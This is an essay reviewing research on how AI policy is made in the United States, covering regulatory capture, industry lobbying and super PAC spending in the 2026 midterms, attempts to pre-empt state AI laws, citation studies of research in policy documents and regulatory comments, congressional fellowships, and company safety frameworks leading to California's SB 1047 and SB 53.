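The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Compulsory audits of advanced AI would cost a handful of companies a lot of money, so each has good reason to hire lobbyists. Everyone would benefit from a somewhat lower risk of disaster, but each person's share of that benefit would be small, so few people will spend much time or money fighting for it. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) takes a strong version of this view, arguing that corporations "tend to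 get the policies they bought and paid for".

### What counts as capture

Writers on AI usually call this danger regulatory capture. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account, companies already in a market seek strict rules, such as licences, because these keep competitors out. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture more broadly, as occurring when a policy goes against the public interest because industry influenced policymakers through particular channels. This definition also covers successful lobbying for harmfully weak laws, but not for rules that serve the public interest.

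AI policy seems especially prone to capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) attributes this to rapid innovation, concentrated resources and officials' dependence on companies for technical advice.

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024. They spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics, think-tank experts and grantmakers, mostly in the United States, and did not invite anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a list of channels and asked which mattered most.

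| Channel | Interviews that named it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would cost America an "arms race" with China |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with policymakers |
| Influence on academic research | 10 | Funding laboratories, or supplying computing power that universities lack |
| Control of information | 9 | Disclosing less about GPT-4 than OpenAI had about earlier models |
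| Status | 7 | Politicians wanting to be close to a famous chief executive |

Experts also named influence on the media in seven interviews, but donations and gifts in only four. These counts reflect what worried the experts, not how far any channel changed a law. The list may have prompted some answers, and the study left out company employees, who might have disputed others. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They mainly feared weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors, which is the danger Stigler described.

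In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion from news coverage. They identified 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 examples in 100 articles published around the negotiations on the EU AI Act and three international AI summits. The most common patterns were narratives about regulation, such as the claim that it "stifles innovation", and companies evading existing law or interpreting it contentiously. This is good evidence that companies try to influence policy in many ways. But a company can repeat a claim without changing any rule, so many of the 249 examples would count only as attempts under the two-part definition.

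One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to argue in the "technical weeds", where they have more data than anyone else. This complicates the case for more technical research, because a debate about how to measure a model's abilities may favour the companies that own the models. Independent tests would reduce that advantage, though, so if capture is the problem, it matters a great deal who pays for the research. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and funding for research that is independent of industry.

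### Whether business comments change rules

American agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before issuing the final version. Researchers can therefore compare what businesses asked for with what they got. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews these comparisons, whose results conflict.

Early studies found little evidence that businesses had disproportionate influence. With more data, the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee and her colleagues found that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have more influence on final rules. Love then examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text. Agencies often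 cited well-resourced groups only to reject their requests. Love explains this as a way to prepare for lawsuits while keeping control of the policy. Studies that use software to analyse very large numbers of comments find, at best, weak links between requests and final rules.

Public comments are also only one way to influence a rule. A company that persuaded officials before they published the draft would have no changes left to request, and a comparison of the draft with the final rule would miss its influence. Tran and colleagues found that businesses' comments on AI contained less evidence than other groups' comments of equal length.

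Even a close match between a rule and a company's wishes would not prove that the company had captured the regulator, as the political scientist Daniel Carpenter has pointed out. If an agency drops a plan to license AI developers after companies criticise it, the companies may have captured the agency, but its own economists may have disliked the plan, or the criticism may have been right. Anyone who alleges capture has to show what the agency would otherwise have done, how the companies changed its decision and why the public was worse off as a result. A company's defeat in the final vote does not prove that it lacked influence either, because it may already have had the clauses it feared most removed.

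### Lobbying

Spending on lobbying is easier to measure than its effect. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group POGO. The total was 61 percent higher than a year earlier and exceeded the $6 million in the latest request to fund a technology office for Congress for a whole year. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

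These totals don't show what the companies asked for. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying and OpenAI $2.22 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. Anthropic, the bigger spender, asked for governments to have the power to block risky models. The election spending also contradicts an advocate quoted by POGO, who said that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

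### The 2026 midterm elections

Much of the election money went through super PACs, American committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Campaign Legal Center gives a larger figure of more than $180 million because it counts donations, including those to groups that don't disclose their donors. Its total also combines money from donors with opposing aims.

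One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national standard. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive gave Public First $1 million and that the company gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of the money went to elections.

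The table shows results for some of the main contested races, using figures from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

| Network | Race | Spending | Outcome for the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | New York 12th, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores | Won |
| Leading the Future and a pro-data-centre group | South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
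| Leading the Future | Montana 1st | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Lost (Flint conceded) |
| Leading the Future | North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in her primary | Lost in November |
| Leading the Future | Florida 25th | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | Won |
| Public First | New York 12th, Democratic primary | About $15 million for Bores | Lost |
| Public First | Alabama 2nd | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in his primary | Lost in November |
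| Public First | Florida 25th | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Lost |
| Public First | Colorado 8th | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Won |
| Public First | Nebraska, Senate | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Won |

Each network won two of its five races. Public First backed Bores, who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a law on advanced AI models, but he lost even though Public First spent almost twice as much as Leading the Future. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Leading the Future gained little from beating him because the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety.

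Most of the November results probably owe more to a good year for Democrats than to anything the networks did. Most Republicans backed by either side lost. Overall win rates are even less informative, because Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. White calls this a "back the winners" strategy. Small donations to candidates who would win anyway can buy or reward loyalty, and they make the committee look successful.

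The election results also don't measure how much the spending frightened legislators. One who saw $8 million go into a campaign against Bores might quietly drop a bill. The defeats should reduce that fear. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million left in a fund that had started at around $100 million.

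The money may also make AI a more partisan subject. Rouhandeh (2026) reported in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* that, by late October, groups sceptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. Such spending could speed up the loss of bipartisan opportunities that Jacobson and colleagues described.

### The attempts to stop states from regulating AI

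Since 2025, industry and its opponents have clashed most clearly over pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Because the federal government regulates AI very little, a bar on state laws would leave developers with few binding rules in the United States.

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget bill that would have banned states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Several large technology companies and investors wanted the ban. Anthropic's chief executive opposed it, as did 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Senators tried tying it to broadband funding and then shortening it to five years, but the compromise failed. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

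Republican leaders tried again that November, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They hoped to add the measure to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass, but left it out in December. President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December that set up a Justice Department group to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. The order cannot repeal a state law by itself.

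In the next attempt, on 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would block state laws on AI development for three years. In return, the Great American AI Act would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer groups objected. An AI safety group complained in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

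By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general ban on state AI laws. The dispute over the executive order continues. Addicting Info's October explainer, *Who gets to regulate AI?*, describes a court fight over Colorado's AI law as the test case. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith and two co-authors (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to survive but think Congress could now agree on a federal standard.

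Supporters of pre-emption made four attempts in about 13 months, while Republicans held the White House and both chambers, and never got a statute. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that industry always gets the legislation it lobbies for. But supporters can keep trying, so their opponents have to defeat every attempt. Supporters have also moved from a ten-year ban with nothing in exchange to a three-year ban with audits, which more legislators might accept.

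### Companies that want rules and voters who reject data centres

AI companies also disagree with one another, as Anthropic's support for SB 53 and for a lower compute threshold shows. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed said a company might ask for regulation because it cares about safety or wants to embarrass a rival whose conduct is unpopular. It may also want the law to require what it already does, so that its competitors have to pay for the same precautions. Outsiders cannot easily tell these motives apart, and many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

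*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that shut out competitors. Its author worries at least as much about pressure on an AI regulator from other groups whose incomes AI threatens, such as doctors, lawyers, universities and media companies. If that is right, organised interests could make rules too strict in some areas and too weak in others.

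Voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November, as Stan reported. Anger about data centres also helped Democrats in key races, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). Darline Graham's opponent used the industry's support for her against her, calling her "Data Center Darline". But a data centre is easy to oppose because it is a building in a particular town and may raise electricity bills there. A vote against one doesn't show that the same people would campaign for audits or follow an argument about how to test a model.

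### What to expect from the next bill

The next serious federal proposal will probably combine pre-emption of state laws with some duties for developers, including audits. If organised interests decide the outcome, the pre-emption is likely to survive the negotiations, while the audits become voluntary or apply to hardly any developers. The edits are likely to follow the companies' requests, however good the research behind the original text was.

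If other groups can influence policy when the industry is divided, the duties most likely to pass are those that at least one large developer supports, as happened with SB 53 after the veto of SB 1047. Researchers could then improve a proposal's chances by finding out which precautions some companies already take and writing them into the draft.

If public opinion matters most, Congress is likely to begin with subjects that voters notice, such as data centres and children's use of chatbots, even if industry is united in opposition. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) describes a possible alliance of progressive Democrats and populist Republicans that would do roughly this, and would also pause AI development and raise taxes on AI companies. The think tank prefers a rival coalition of moderates who would combine some safeguards with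 faster adoption. Technical details, such as who chooses the auditors, would attract little public attention under either coalition, so companies would have the most influence there.

If the earlier explanations are right, research has a larger role, and legislators would be expected to change a proposal when the evidence changes. For instance, they would replace a fixed compute threshold once reliable tests exist, even if the leading companies would rather keep it. To tell whether research or organised interests had more influence on a bill, someone would have to save each version and compare the changes with what companies, campaigners and researchers had asked for, including their private requests, which will be the hardest to obtain.

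## Whether the research names mechanisms and how much of it reaches policymakers

Comparing every draft of a bill with what each group asked for would take years, so researchers have mostly counted things that are easier to find. Some have sorted AI research and policies by subject, and others have counted how often policy documents and public comments refer to research.

### What the research contains

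Perry and Uuk wrote in 2019 that no AI policy research identified mechanisms for bringing about change. Maas's 2023 review, *Advanced AI Governance*, covers a very similar topic, "pathways to influence", in its part on options. These are ways for some actors to shape another actor's decision about whether and how to use its powers. For example, if a government could license AI developers, one pathway might be for a campaign group or standards body to persuade ministers to do so.

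Maas warned that where his review listed an actor or a lever without sources, he had found little work on it. He also wrote that most of the field's work tried to reduce uncertainty about the problem, such as how AI will develop and who will deploy it, and that there was less organised literature on drafting concrete proposals. He set out to arrange the literature by topic rather than count it, so his review doesn't show how large this imbalance was. Still, the flat "no" to whether the research names mechanisms was out of date by 2021, when Stix and Maas published their paper on how rival groups could agree on a policy.

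The review probably misses some relevant work and includes some that is less relevant. Maas estimated that it captured at best about 70 percent of the research on many questions, partly because much of it was unpublished. A private memo to a minister is more likely than a journal article to explain who should do what, so the missing work may include a lot about mechanisms. He also included research on other technologies if it held lessons for AI, but a history of arms control can explain how a treaty was signed without working out the equivalent for AI.

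Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, measured policies instead of papers. They chose five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. They wrote a scoring guide for each goal, using text-analysis software and advice from specialists. Each goal had its own set of documents, from 10 on antitrust to 28 on industrial policy. The tool measures how strongly a proposal emphasises each goal.

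One of their measures, cosine similarity, compares a policy with parts of a scoring guide. In its simplest form, software turns each text into a list of numbers, such as how often it uses certain words, and calculates:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Here *a* and *b* are the two lists, *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |*a*| is the square root of the sum of the squares in *a*. Suppose a guide uses the word "audit" once and "tariff" never, so its list is (1, 0). A text that uses "audit" three times and "tariff" once scores 3 ÷ √10, or 0.95. A text with those counts reversed scores 0.32. But the first text would get the same score whether it was a carefully drafted law or a speech by someone who wishes AI companies were audited.

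Carvão and colleagues say they measure emphasis, not effectiveness. None of their five goals concerns feasibility, legal authority or enforcement, so their instrument does not measure whether proposals name a mechanism. Researchers could probably write a scoring guide for that too.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) made a much larger count in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that five leading AI companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. With the help of a language model, they classed 1,178 of these, about one in eight, as safety and reliability research, which they call "AI governance research". Much of it is engineering, such as work on making models behave as intended. The sample leaves out think tanks and the centres at Oxford and Cambridge. Most papers also had to use a term such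 as "language model" or "GPT" in the title or abstract to be included, so a study of how a legislature handles AI liability could easily be missing. The one-in-eight figure therefore can't be used to test the complaint about mechanisms.

Their findings on AI systems in use are more relevant. Only 4 percent of the companies' papers and 6 percent of the universities' dealt with high-stakes topics such as medical and financial uses, persuasion, misinformation or copyright. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. An agency that has to decide whether a chatbot is misleading patients needs evidence from real conversations, but the developer holds the records. Strauss and colleagues want outside researchers to have access. Without it, officials may have to enforce a law with very little independent research to help them.

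Two people could test Perry and Uuk's claim directly by reading a random sample of papers that recommend a policy and separately recording whether each paper describes a full mechanism or only names an instrument. The work would be simple but tedious, and it is hard to find anyone who has done it.

### What policy documents cite

The usual way to measure whether research reaches policymakers is to look for it in the reference lists of policy documents. Overton, a large database, collects these documents from governments, think tanks and international bodies, and its software identifies the research they cite. Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024), in *Science cited in policy documents*, matched the database with 18.3 million academic publications from 2010 to 2019. By June 2020, at least one policy document had cited 3.9 percent of them. The differences between fields were large:

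| Field | Share with at least one policy citation | Policy citations per cited publication |
|---|---|---|
| Social sciences and humanities | 12.3% | 3.6 |
| Life and earth sciences | 6.0% | 2.1 |
| Biomedical and health sciences | 5.7% | 1.9 |
| Mathematics and computer science | 0.9% | 1.8 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 0.6% | 1.4 |

AI governance research falls partly in the first row and partly in the fourth. An article on liability law has a fair chance of being cited in a policy document, much higher than that of a paper on how to check a chip's location. The lower chance of citation doesn't make the chip paper less useful, because an inspector could use its method every day without any policy document mentioning its source.

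Policy documents had also cited a larger share of older publications, 6.5 percent of those from 2010 but only 0.8 percent of those from 2019. Much of the research on advanced AI is only a few years old, so a low citation rate might simply reflect its age. Policy documents had cited about 8 percent of review articles but only 0.4 percent of conference papers, the form in which computer scientists publish much of their work. Fang and colleagues also had to leave out everything without a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give to academic papers, so a forum post such as Flynn's would never appear in such a count, however many officials had read it.

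Most policy documents cite no research. Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, looked at 17.5 million documents in the Overton database and found scholarly references in 7.7 percent of them, with 14,633 references in one document. The rate varied a lot by country, language and type of source, so an apparent difference between two governments may only reflect which documents Overton collects and how well the software reads them.

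Research can also reach officials second-hand. In *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026) used about 2 million American policy documents from 1998 to 2021 to trace what government bodies cite. The policy documents these bodies cited most often came from think tanks if they referred to scientific research, and usually from other parts of government if they did not. A congressional committee might therefore rely on a paper about compute thresholds through a think tank's summary, which a search for direct citations would miss. In *How does scientific research influence policymaking?*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish four such pathways between research articles and AI policy documents.

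The choice of think tank may affect which party's policymakers pay attention to research. Kim and colleagues found that congressional committees cited left-leaning think tanks more under Democratic control and right-leaning ones more under Republican control. In an earlier study, Furnas and two co-authors found that only 5 percent of the scientific papers cited in policy documents were cited by both the left and the right. A researcher who wants support from both parties may therefore need more than one think tank to take up the work. Policy documents that cited science circulated more across ideological lines, but their subjects may already have been less divisive. The data end before most AI laws were passed, so the pattern for AI could be different.

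### What people sent to American regulators

Public comments show what outsiders tell officials while a decision is still open. Tran and colleagues searched the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, for terms such as "frontier model" and "large language model". From 208 results, they kept 40 dockets (files for proposed rules or requests for information) from ten agencies. Each was strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. The dockets contained 13,698 comments. Tran and colleagues removed more than 10,000 that were under two pages long, mostly from individuals, as well as near-identical letters from organised campaigns, leaving 2,664 comments.

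They then used a language model to find each sentence that cited a source and match it to that source. To check the results, they marked up 101 comments by hand. The model found about 90 percent of the sentences they had marked, and about 82 percent of the sentences it identified were correct. They sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites, using fixed rules where they could and a second model, web searches and manual coding for the rest.

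Long comments naturally contain more citations, so a simple average would have favoured groups that write a lot. The researchers instead estimated an equation of roughly this form, with further adjustments for the organisation and the docket:

expected citations = e^(*a* + *b* + 1.26 × log of comment length)

The value of *b* depends on the type of commenter and is zero for businesses. For universities it was 0.876, so a university's comment had e^0.876, or 2.4, times as many citations as a business comment of the same length. At a typical length, a business comment had about 4 citations and a university's had nearly 10. A comment twice as long has about 2^1.26, or 2.4, times as many citations.

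The table compares each group with businesses, which count as 1 in every column. An asterisk marks a difference that could be due to chance.

| Commenter | All citations | Research articles | Government documents | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.6* | 1.2* |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 | 2.8* |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Trade associations | 1.7 | 1.1* | 2.3 | 3.3 |
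| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The model's mistakes could affect small differences but are unlikely to explain an eightfold one. Universities supply regulators with far more research than businesses do. This counts against a simple version of the capture argument, in which companies overwhelm an agency with technical literature, though companies can also reach officials through lobbying, the media and hearings.

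The last column is more relevant to mechanisms, because an agency needs legal authority for anything it does and has to defend its rules in court. Universities did not clearly cite more law than businesses, while trade associations, which often represent those businesses, cited more than three times as much. A group can cite a statute without explaining how an agency could use it. Still, the pattern is what one would expect from Leung's 2017 question about policy research, with academics supplying findings and other groups supplying more of the material for turning findings into a rule or blocking one.

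Of 779 commenters, 56 percent also cited themselves at least once, but 38 organisations made 55 percent of all the self-citations, an average of 55 each. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations. Tran and colleagues found no reliable difference between the types of commenter, though they had expected businesses to cite themselves more, as food companies had in an earlier study of public health consultations.

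Self-citation explains part of the universities' lead. About 40 percent of the research they cited was their own, compared with 16 percent for businesses. If those shares held for comments of equal length, excluding self-citations would lower the ratio from about eight to between five and six. Experts can reasonably cite their own results, but an official learns less from ten citations to one laboratory than from ten citations to different laboratories.

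Because civil society groups cite every kind of source, Tran and colleagues describe them as "honest brokers", who widen officials' options. Businesses look more like "issue advocates", who narrow those options. But the data don't record which policies the comments supported. A campaign group could cite research, laws and news reports all in support of the same ban.

About 42 percent of the research citations were to preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. Fewer than half of those preprints had later appeared in a peer-reviewed publication, though some were too recent to have had much time to do so. So AI research can reach regulators quickly, often before other scientists have formally checked it.

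Tran and colleagues compare this with Suh and Byrne's finding that preprints rose from 5 percent of citations in "AI policy documents" in 2015 to 40 percent in 2024. That comparison may be misleading. A closely related paper, *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (Suh, Bang and Han, 2025), used the Web of Science, an index of academic publications. If Suh and Byrne did the same, the rise shows what academics who write about AI policy cite, and officials' habits may have changed much less.

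### Why a citation is not influence

A citation in a comment shows only that someone sent the research to the agency. Tran and colleagues did not study what commenters used each citation for, and they could not test the citations' effect because many of the dockets have not produced a regulation. Some comments may not be written mainly for the agency. Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, describe research on organised interests that submitted enormous comments that seemed aimed at "packing the record" for later lawsuits.

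Love found that most citations by the agency itself come with no change to the binding text, so counting each one as a success would greatly exaggerate the influence of comments. Counting citations can also understate influence, because officials can take an idea from a paper while drafting a rule and never cite it.

*Why Comment?* (Kinnard, 2026) examined comments that members of Congress sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, between 2010 and 2022. The commission responded more to high-quality comments than to comments from powerful members, such as committee chairs. Kinnard measured responsiveness by whether the final rule cited the comment, so the finding may not mean that researchers can change rules by writing good comments. The commission may have replied carefully to careful comments without changing the rule.

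It is more useful to measure how often agencies actually change their rules. *When Will They Listen?*, a study of American rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues commenters raised. They did so more than half the time when a comment only asked for clearer wording, but significantly less often when it asked for a change of substance. Agencies also wrote much longer replies to comments about a rule's legal basis, but rarely changed the policy in response. Trade associations' legal citations may therefore get a lot of attention without changing the rule, at least before a case reaches court.

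In a survey that Tran and colleagues cite, 115 former staff of the Environmental Protection Agency said they preferred comments with data and technical recommendations. People tend to describe their own work as more evidence-based than it is, but researchers should probably still propose a specific change to the text rather than send a general statement of concern.

### Simplified findings and working relationships

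In *Troubling translation*, Oduro, Marwick, Johnson and Meyer (2025) use two American case studies to question a common assumption in advice to researchers, that policymakers would use research findings if someone explained them simply. They conclude that getting research into policy depends on building relationships and understanding the different conditions under which academics, officials and practitioners work. They also recommend government channels that already let researchers take part in policymaking but that many academics don't know about.

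Their first case is the consortium around the US AI Safety Institute, a testing centre that has since been renamed. The consortium brought together more than 290 companies and other organisations, according to NIST, the standards agency that runs the institute. Members worked with government scientists on five subjects, including model evaluations and the risks of generative AI. Before starting a study, a researcher in such a group can find out what an agency is trying to measure, which is hard to learn from its published documents.

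The second is the Public Technology Leadership Collaborative, a network of more than 500 scholars, practitioners and officials at every level of American government. According to Data & Society's page on the network, it offers officials peer learning, timely responses to policy questions and introductions to experts. A phone call to the right specialist could help a state legislator's office with a week to comment on a chatbot bill more than a well-written literature review would.

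Three of the four researchers work at Data & Society, whose policy staff work closely with the network, so they had reason to think well of it. The two cases also can't show how much relationships add, because the study has no comparison group of similar officials who received the same research from strangers. But the conclusion is consistent with the Brazilian experiment, in which mayors heard about the research from an association they already trusted.

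If relationships matter this much, citation counts will miss a good deal of influence, especially where researchers and officials work together most closely, because advice given over the phone leaves no citations. The counts also don't show which explanations of the gap are right. Policy documents might cite AI governance papers less than other social science of the same age because the field has not settled on what to recommend, because nobody takes the papers to officials, or because companies have persuaded officials to ignore them.

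Starting with rules that governments have adopted and working backwards may be more informative. Drafts, consultation records and interviews may show which research the drafters used and who brought it to them. This method can show how successful proposals came to be adopted, but it can't estimate how much research is wasted, because it misses the good proposals that no government took up.

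## Which proposals became policy and what carried them

Some adopted rules can be traced to research from only a few years earlier. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy on how it would handle dangerous abilities in its models, based on an idea it had developed with a small research group. Two years later, California required every large developer to publish something similar. Two researchers proposed in 2021 that governments test AI systems themselves, and by the end of 2023 Britain had an institute doing so. People who cite these cases argue that the gap between research and policy is overstated. Some critics go further and argue that a small, well-funded network has had too much influence.

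### The fellows in Congress

The best-known version of this criticism is an October 2023 Politico investigation, summarised in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023). Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators were working on AI legislation with Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and each of them had one of these fellows. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who sat on a committee that had just announced plans to license AI developers. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay for such placements.

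Critics said Open Philanthropy had a conflict of interest, because it had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017 and one of its founders was married to Anthropic's president. Critics also said the fellows would draw Congress's attention towards long-term risks and away from rules that would constrain technology companies immediately.

Open Philanthropy funded the placements through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which runs the Horizon Fellowship. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied to the critics in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Horizon gives fellows about ten weeks of part-time training, then fellows and offices choose each other and agree on the work. Zwetsloot said that Horizon took no policy positions, that its funder was "really hands-off", and that it refused money from donors who wanted particular policies.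 He added that some people who had worked for AI companies were quite critical of them.

This addresses the worry that a funder gives fellows instructions, but it deals less well with the worry that a programme mostly attracts people who already share the funder's concerns and so don't need instructions. Horizon says it doesn't screen applicants for their views. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, some fellows have published essays against heavy regulation of AI, and Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

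The Examiner also linked one placement to the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the bill in August 2025. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape it. Tim Stretton of the watchdog POGO called such arrangements a conflict of interest and described the fellows as staffers the AI industry was inserting into Congress. That description fits this case badly, because Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, opposed the bill. Congress left the act out of the final defence bill in December 2025.

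Better evidence of influence comes from RAND, a large think tank that also received money from Open Philanthropy. In October 2023 its chief executive, Jason Matheny, told an internal meeting that its analyses had "informed new export controls" and an action the White House would take the following week. President Biden signed his executive order on AI at the end of that month. Matheny had reason to tell his staff that their work mattered, but he was describing a specific document before it came out. If he was right, think-tank research affected American policy within months, though President Trump revoked the order 15 months later.

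The Senate's own work suggests less influence. The road map for AI legislation that Schumer's group published in May 2024 and its supporting material mentioned existential risks only once, according to Roll Call. The fellows may have improved details that outsiders can't see, but any effort to use them to make Congress prioritize catastrophic risk had not succeeded by then.

Critics have kept making the charge anyway. *The $43 Billion Machine*, by the partisan campaign group Bull Moose Project, counts $5.9 billion already spent by a group of donors that includes Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder. Moskovitz's foundation gives much of its money to global health, so a total like this is weak evidence about AI policy. A fellow working in a senator's office is evidence of access, and following individual proposals makes it easier to judge whether that access changed anything.

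### Published safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's statement of which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. For example, if tests show that a model could help a beginner make a biological weapon, the framework might require the company to add safeguards against misuse and theft before releasing the model, or to stop developing it until those safeguards exist.

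ARC Evals, a research group now called METR, developed the idea under the name "responsible scaling policies", and Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. The British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its upcoming AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. According to METR, 12 companies had published a framework by March 2025, and no government could penalise those that had missed the deadline.

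In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Californian state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill that would turn similar promises into legal duties. In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill and often help write it. The sponsors of SB 1047 included the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation that had received money from Open Philanthropy. So the critics were right that one funder supported much of this activity, although most of the industry opposed the bill.

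OpenAI, Meta, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Californian members of Congress. Among AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, while Fei-Fei Li of Stanford thought it would harm universities and developers of open models. Anthropic asked for changes, and Wiener made some of them, dropping a planned state agency and limiting the attorney general's power to sue a developer before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in risky settings.

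Newsom also announced that he would seek expert advice, and he chose Li as one of three people to lead the work. Their final report, in June 2025, recommended that developers publish more about their safety practices, that the state collect reports of serious incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers and encourage outside assessment. Wiener's new bill, SB 53, had at first dealt mainly with whistleblowers. In July he added publication requirements in line with the report.

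He could do so partly because the US Senate had voted down the ban on state AI laws a few days earlier. Axios (2025) described how advocacy groups helped to defeat it. Ted Cruz, the Republican senator behind the ban, had tied it to broadband grants so that it would qualify for a budget bill. The groups warned that a state that regulated AI could lose its share of the whole $42 billion programme, not only of the $500 million in new money. Marsha Blackburn, the ban's loudest Republican opponent, then agreed with Cruz on the five-year compromise, which had exceptions for children's safety and people's likenesses, as Andrews reported. The groups said that a loophole would still deprive her state, Tennessee, of its protections for children and artists, and she withdrew from the deal. This work required people who could read a draft quickly and knew which senator would care about which clause,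 but it did not require a new theory of AI governance.

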